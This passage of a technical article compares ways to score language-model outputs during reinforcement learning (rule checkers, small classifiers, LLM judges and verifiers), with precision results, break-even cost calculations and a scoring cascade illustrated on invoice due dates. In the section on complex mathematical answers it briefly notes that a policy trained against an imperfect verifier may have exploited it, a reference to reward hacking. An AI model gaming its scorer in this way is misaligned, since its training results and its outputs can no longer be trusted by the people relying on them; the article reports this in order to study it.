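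| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one at a time | 85.8% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, all together | 76.5% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, one at a time | 82.6% | 83.5% |

Even the best judge was ten points less precise than the rule checker on hard constraints. The table also shows that asking Qwen3-32B about one constraint at a time raised its precision on soft constraints by nine points without any training, though this takes more calls.

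The small classifiers weren't in this test. Their precision was measured in a second test, on held-out data, where the correct label was the average of five verdicts from Gemini 3.0 Pro. The 0.6-billion-parameter classifiers scored 85.2%, the 4-billion ones 91.3% and Qwen3-32B 79.5%. The paper's headline gain of 12 points in precision is for the 4-billion classifiers, and the gain for the 0.6-billion ones is about six points.

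Gemini 3.0 Pro had also labelled the classifiers' training data, so this test measures how well they learned to imitate Gemini more than whether people would agree with them. If people accept 88.7% of the responses that Gemini passes, as they did with the older version, the classifiers' precision by human standards could be anywhere from roughly 76% to 90%. Qwen3-32B's measured precision is 83.5%. Gemini agrees with 85.2% of the small classifiers' passes, and the lower bound (0.852 × 0.887) assumes that people would reject all of the other 14.8%. The upper bound assumes that people would accept them all. The policies' benchmark scores are better evidence for the small classifiers than these precision figures.

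### Answers that need a stronger verifier

A scorer that uses less compute can also ruin training. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen policy on two sets of problems. One has mostly numerical answers, and the other has answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions, which have many correct written forms. Each scorer compared the policy's answer with a reference answer. The table gives the policy's average score on several benchmarks.

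| Scorer | Trained on mostly numerical answers | Trained on complex answers |
|---|---|---|
| policy before training | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| rule checker | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| fine-tuned verifier, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of scorer made less than two points of difference when the answers were easy to compare. But training with the small verifier on answers that were hard to compare left the policy worse than it was before training, even though the verifier had agreed with people 82.7% of the time on a test of 168 difficult comparisons. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage. They don't show what the policy had learned to write, but the result would fit the kind of exploitation that Huang and colleagues observed.

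The rule checker agreed with people on only 6% of those 168 comparisons, while people usually sided with the judge, OpenAI's o3. This isn't the rule checker's normal accuracy, because the test contains only cases where it and o3 had disagreed.

A small model can be a strong verifier. Qwen3-4B, a general model not fine-tuned for this task, agreed with people 92.3% of the time, compared with 88.7% for a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter verifier. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest agreement, 95.2%, and uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token. It may have had an advantage in the training comparison because it also generated the complex problems and their reference answers.

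Comparing an invoice's due date with a reference date is like the numerical case, so the scorer that costs least to run is enough. Deciding without a reference whether "30 jours fin de mois" makes 30 June the right date is more like the complex case. A classifier should be used for that only after it has been tested on payment terms specifically.

### Cheap judges, tiny encoders and scorers without training data

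At least one commercial judge is cheap enough to weaken the usual argument for a small classifier, which assumes that judges are expensive. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to refuse harmful requests using Jev, a judge that answers a fixed question with a probability instead of text. Each run had 300 steps of 256 outputs, and its judge calls cost between $1.60 and $2.20, or 0.002 to 0.003 cents per output. Jev also detected refusals well, with an F1 of 0.89 on human-labelled responses. No one seems to have tested it on invoices, but at this price an engineer should try such a judge before collecting training data.

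PrefBERT is at the other extreme, an encoder with only 150 million parameters. In *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Liang, Li and colleagues trained it to predict 1-to-5 ratings of long answers. The input is a reference answer followed by the answer to be rated. The target is (rating − 1) ÷ 4, so a rating of 4 becomes 0.75. GRPO uses the predicted value directly as the reward.

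GPT-4 rated a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained with this reward above a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without this training, but below models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. Training used four workstation GPUs. Rewards based on word overlap with the reference made the policies worse than they were before training. An encoder of this size can therefore supply a useful reward, at least for general quality as rated by GPT-4.

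PrefBERT is weaker evidence that a small classifier can score format. In one example, the prompt asks for a 66-word petition. PrefBERT gave 0.82 to a 58-word response and 0.45 to a 688-word one, while a general reward model with three billion parameters preferred the long one. But PrefBERT doesn't receive the prompt, so it can't check a word limit. It can only detect that the long response differs from the 66-word reference. PrefBERT also needs a reference answer for every prompt, and if an invoice has one, a program can compare the fields exactly.

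A project with no labelled data can use a small general model without training it. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called FLIP. The model is given only the response and predicts the instruction that produced it. The reward is the F1 word overlap between the predicted instruction and the real one. In one example, the instruction was to give the root meaning of "politics" and end every sentence with an emoji. For the response that complied, the predicted instruction mentioned an emoji, and the F1 was 0.37. For a response with a single emoji, the prediction didn't mention one, and the F1 was 0.17.

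Across 13 small models, FLIP picked the best of four responses 34.5% of the time. The same models used as ordinary judges did so 17% to 21% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. The gap is partly due to the scoring, because Wang and colleagues counted ties as errors, and a judge that gives marks out of ten probably ties far more often than FLIP's word-overlap score. FLIP also did better as a training reward, raising a policy's average on five benchmarks from 62.3% to 64.6%, compared with 63.5% when the same 1.7-billion-parameter model was used as a judge.

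FLIP suits long, open-ended answers but is a poor choice for scoring format and abstention. On instructions with precise requirements, it scored 23.3%, slightly below chance. Wang and colleagues left out one-word answers, which contain too little information about the instruction, and safety prompts, where the right response is to refuse. An invoice output with its total in quotation marks would suggest the same instruction as a correct output, and `null` would suggest the same instruction for the dated invoice as for the undated one.

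### The break-even point

When a classifier and a judge are equally accurate, the choice depends on how many outputs they will score. The classifier has a fixed cost at the start and then saves a little on each output:

break-even number of outputs = (data cost + training cost) ÷ (judge's cost per output − classifier's cost per output)

A run of 100 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 8 outputs per prompt, produces 102,400 outputs. Zeng and colleagues list the same batch settings, so their training times can be used to estimate the saving. Replacing Qwen3-32B with three 0.6-billion-parameter classifiers saved 15.3 hours on 64 chips, or 979 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that is $1,958 for the run, or 1.9 cents per output. Most of the saving comes from chips spending less time idle while the judge scores outputs.

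Assume the following fixed costs:

- 30,000 labels from a large judge at half a cent each: $150
- eight hours of human checking at $40, enough for about 1,500 labels at 19 seconds each: $320
- 15 chip-hours for training and tests: $30
- 20 hours of an engineer's time at $75: $1,500

The total is $2,000, three-quarters of it for the engineer. The break-even points are then:

| Judge that the classifiers replace | Saving per 100 steps | Saving per output | Break-even |
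|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | $1,958 | 1.9 cents | 105,000 outputs (102 steps) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | $474 | 0.46 cents | 432,000 outputs (422 steps) |
| a judge at Jev's highest price | at most $2.93 | 0.003 cents | 70 million outputs (68,000 steps) |

The last row assumes the classifier costs nothing to run and the calls to the judge don't slow down training. Even so, a classifier would need hundreds of long runs to pay for itself. The reasons to build one instead of using such a judge are better accuracy, privacy for the invoices, or a scorer that no supplier can change partway through a run.

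The break-even point of 102 steps in the first row is uncertain. It is based on a measured difference of 15.3 hours, but the difference in scoring time, 291 milliseconds per response, adds up to only 8.3 hours over 102,400 outputs if the judge scores them one after another. The rest may come from other differences between the runs. With a saving of 8.3 hours, the break-even point is 188 steps.

Labels also go out of date when the schema or the policy changes. If the classifier needs new data every 100 steps on average and each update costs $600, the net saving against Qwen3-32B falls from $1,958 to $1,358 per 100 steps, and the break-even point moves to about 147 steps. Against Qwen2.5-32B, the classifier never pays for itself, because each update costs more than the $474 saved between updates.

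An update for a schema change alone should cost much less than $600, because the validator can relabel the format examples almost for free.

The formula also leaves out the cost of mistakes. At the same chip price, a run of 100 steps with the 0.6-billion-parameter classifiers costs about $1,040. If the classifier ruins one run, as the small verifier did on complex mathematical answers, the fixed cost rises from $2,000 to about $3,040, and the break-even point against Qwen3-32B rises from 102 steps to 155.

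### Choosing a scorer for each property

| Property | Example for invoices | First choice | When to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| syntax | the closing brace is present | the production parser | never |
| schema | `total` is a number | a validator | never, but fix the schema if it contradicts the instruction |
| format rule that exists only in prose | notes must be neutral in tone | an LLM judge, asked about this rule alone | switch to a classifier once the rule is stable and the number of outputs passes break-even |
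| abstention wording | a reply to the bookkeeper in plain English | a required value such as `null`, read by a parser | use a classifier or a cheap judge if replies must be free text |
| warranted abstention, from the document | the invoice states no due date | an answer key | without a key, use a judge that reads the invoice, then a classifier trained on its checked labels |
| warranted abstention, from the policy's ability | French payment terms that the policy often misreads | repeated samples from the policy, compared with a key | repeat the estimate as the policy changes |

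Some hard constraints are stated only in prose, such as "Write no more than two sentences of notes." This one is easy to check approximately in code, and even an imperfect check may be more precise than an LLM judge. A small classifier suits requirements that involve understanding the text, stay the same for a long time, and apply to many outputs.

The abstention rows differ in difficulty. Recognizing that a reply declines to give a date is a narrow language task, and tests of refusal detectors suggest that a trained model can do it well. Deciding whether the invoice supports that reply can require arithmetic, a calendar and some knowledge of French, so xVerify's results with reference answers don't show how well a trained model would do it.

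### A cascade of parser, classifier and judge

An engineer can combine all three scorers so that each output goes only as far as it needs to:

1. Extract the JSON, parse it and validate it. If any of these fails, the output fails.
2. If the training invoice has an answer key, compare the values and stop.
3. Otherwise, give the classifier the invoice and the output, and ask whether the due date, or its absence, is right. A high probability passes the output and a low one fails it.
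4. Send everything in between to the LLM judge.

With a complete answer key, the cascade ends at the second step and the project needs no classifier for due dates.

To set the thresholds, Lee and colleagues define confidence as the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the judge's probability, and choose the lowest cut-off above which at least 95% of verdicts are right. On 100 labelled examples, this gave a cut-off of 0.93. The judge's confidence fell below that for between 14% and 34% of the responses in their four offline test sets.

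A hundred examples are too few to set a threshold precisely. When the supplier updated Jev, the same rule would have lowered the threshold to 0.86 because of one or two examples, so Lee and colleagues kept 0.93. The errors can also be mostly of one kind. In one of their tests, all 30 confident mistakes were responses that Jev should have failed. An engineer should therefore set the two thresholds separately, using several hundred passes for the upper one and several hundred fails for the lower one.

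Suppose that 1,000 invoice outputs arrive and the validator rejects 100. With thresholds of 0.95 and 0.10, the classifier passes 630 of the remaining 900, fails 90 and leaves 180 for the judge. Using the times from TinyJudge, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, the average time per output is

32 + 0.9 × 69 + 0.18 × 360 = 159 ms

Sending all 900 to the judge would take 32 + 0.9 × 360 = 356 ms. The classifier saves time only if the share of outputs it settles is larger than its own time divided by the judge's. That threshold is 69 ÷ 360, or 19%, for Qwen3-32B and 69 ÷ 108, or 64%, for Qwen2.5-32B. The classifier settles 80% in this example, so it saves very little time with the faster judge.

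The judge also has to be more accurate than the classifier on the hard cases, where the classifier is uncertain. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the second judge, but it was right on only 27–37% of the refusal examples where Jev was uncertain, so they kept Jev's probabilities for refusals. A judge can be accurate on ordinary outputs and still do badly on hard ones, so the engineer should test it on the 180 outputs that would reach it.

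The scores within a GRPO group need a common scale. If the classifier returns 0.96 for one correct output and the judge returns 1 for another, GRPO will treat the second as better. Sending the whole group to the judge whenever one output is uncertain would fix this, but if each output independently has a 20% chance of being uncertain, 83% of groups of eight would go to the judge. Turning every verdict into a pass or a fail is simpler, but in the safety experiments Jev's probability worked better as a reward than its yes-or-no answer, so it's worth trying both.

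The next table follows six outputs through the cascade, with invented classifier scores and no answer key.

| Invoice and output | Validator | Classifier | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon, dated; `total` is `"1,240.00"` | fail | – | – | fail |
| Lyon, dated; 12 June | pass | 0.98 | – | pass |
| Lyon, dated; `null` | pass | 0.04 | – | fail |
| Lyon, undated; `null` | pass | 0.97 | – | pass |
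| dated 13 May, "30 jours fin de mois"; 30 June | pass | 0.55 | pass | pass |
| dated 13 May, "30 days net"; `null` | pass | 0.99 | – | pass, wrongly |

The last output should fail, because the due date is 12 June. The classifier has learned that `null` is right when no due date is printed on the invoice, and it scores this output too high for it to be sent to the judge, so a better judge wouldn't help. An upper threshold above 0.99 would send this output to the judge, but also both of the classifier's correct passes in the table. In the safety study, raising the cut-off from 0.93 to 0.99 reduced confident misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of harmful responses, but sent 63% of all responses to the second judge.

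When the classifier has a known weakness, a rule can send the outputs likely to be affected straight to the LLM judge. Here, the rule could select any `null` on an invoice that contains "net", "days" or "jours". It only needs to catch most of the invoices where the classifier is unreliable, and doesn't need to work out the due date itself.

To find unknown weaknesses, people still have to check a random sample of the confident passes. When Lee and colleagues gave stronger judges ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, the judges caught at most one.
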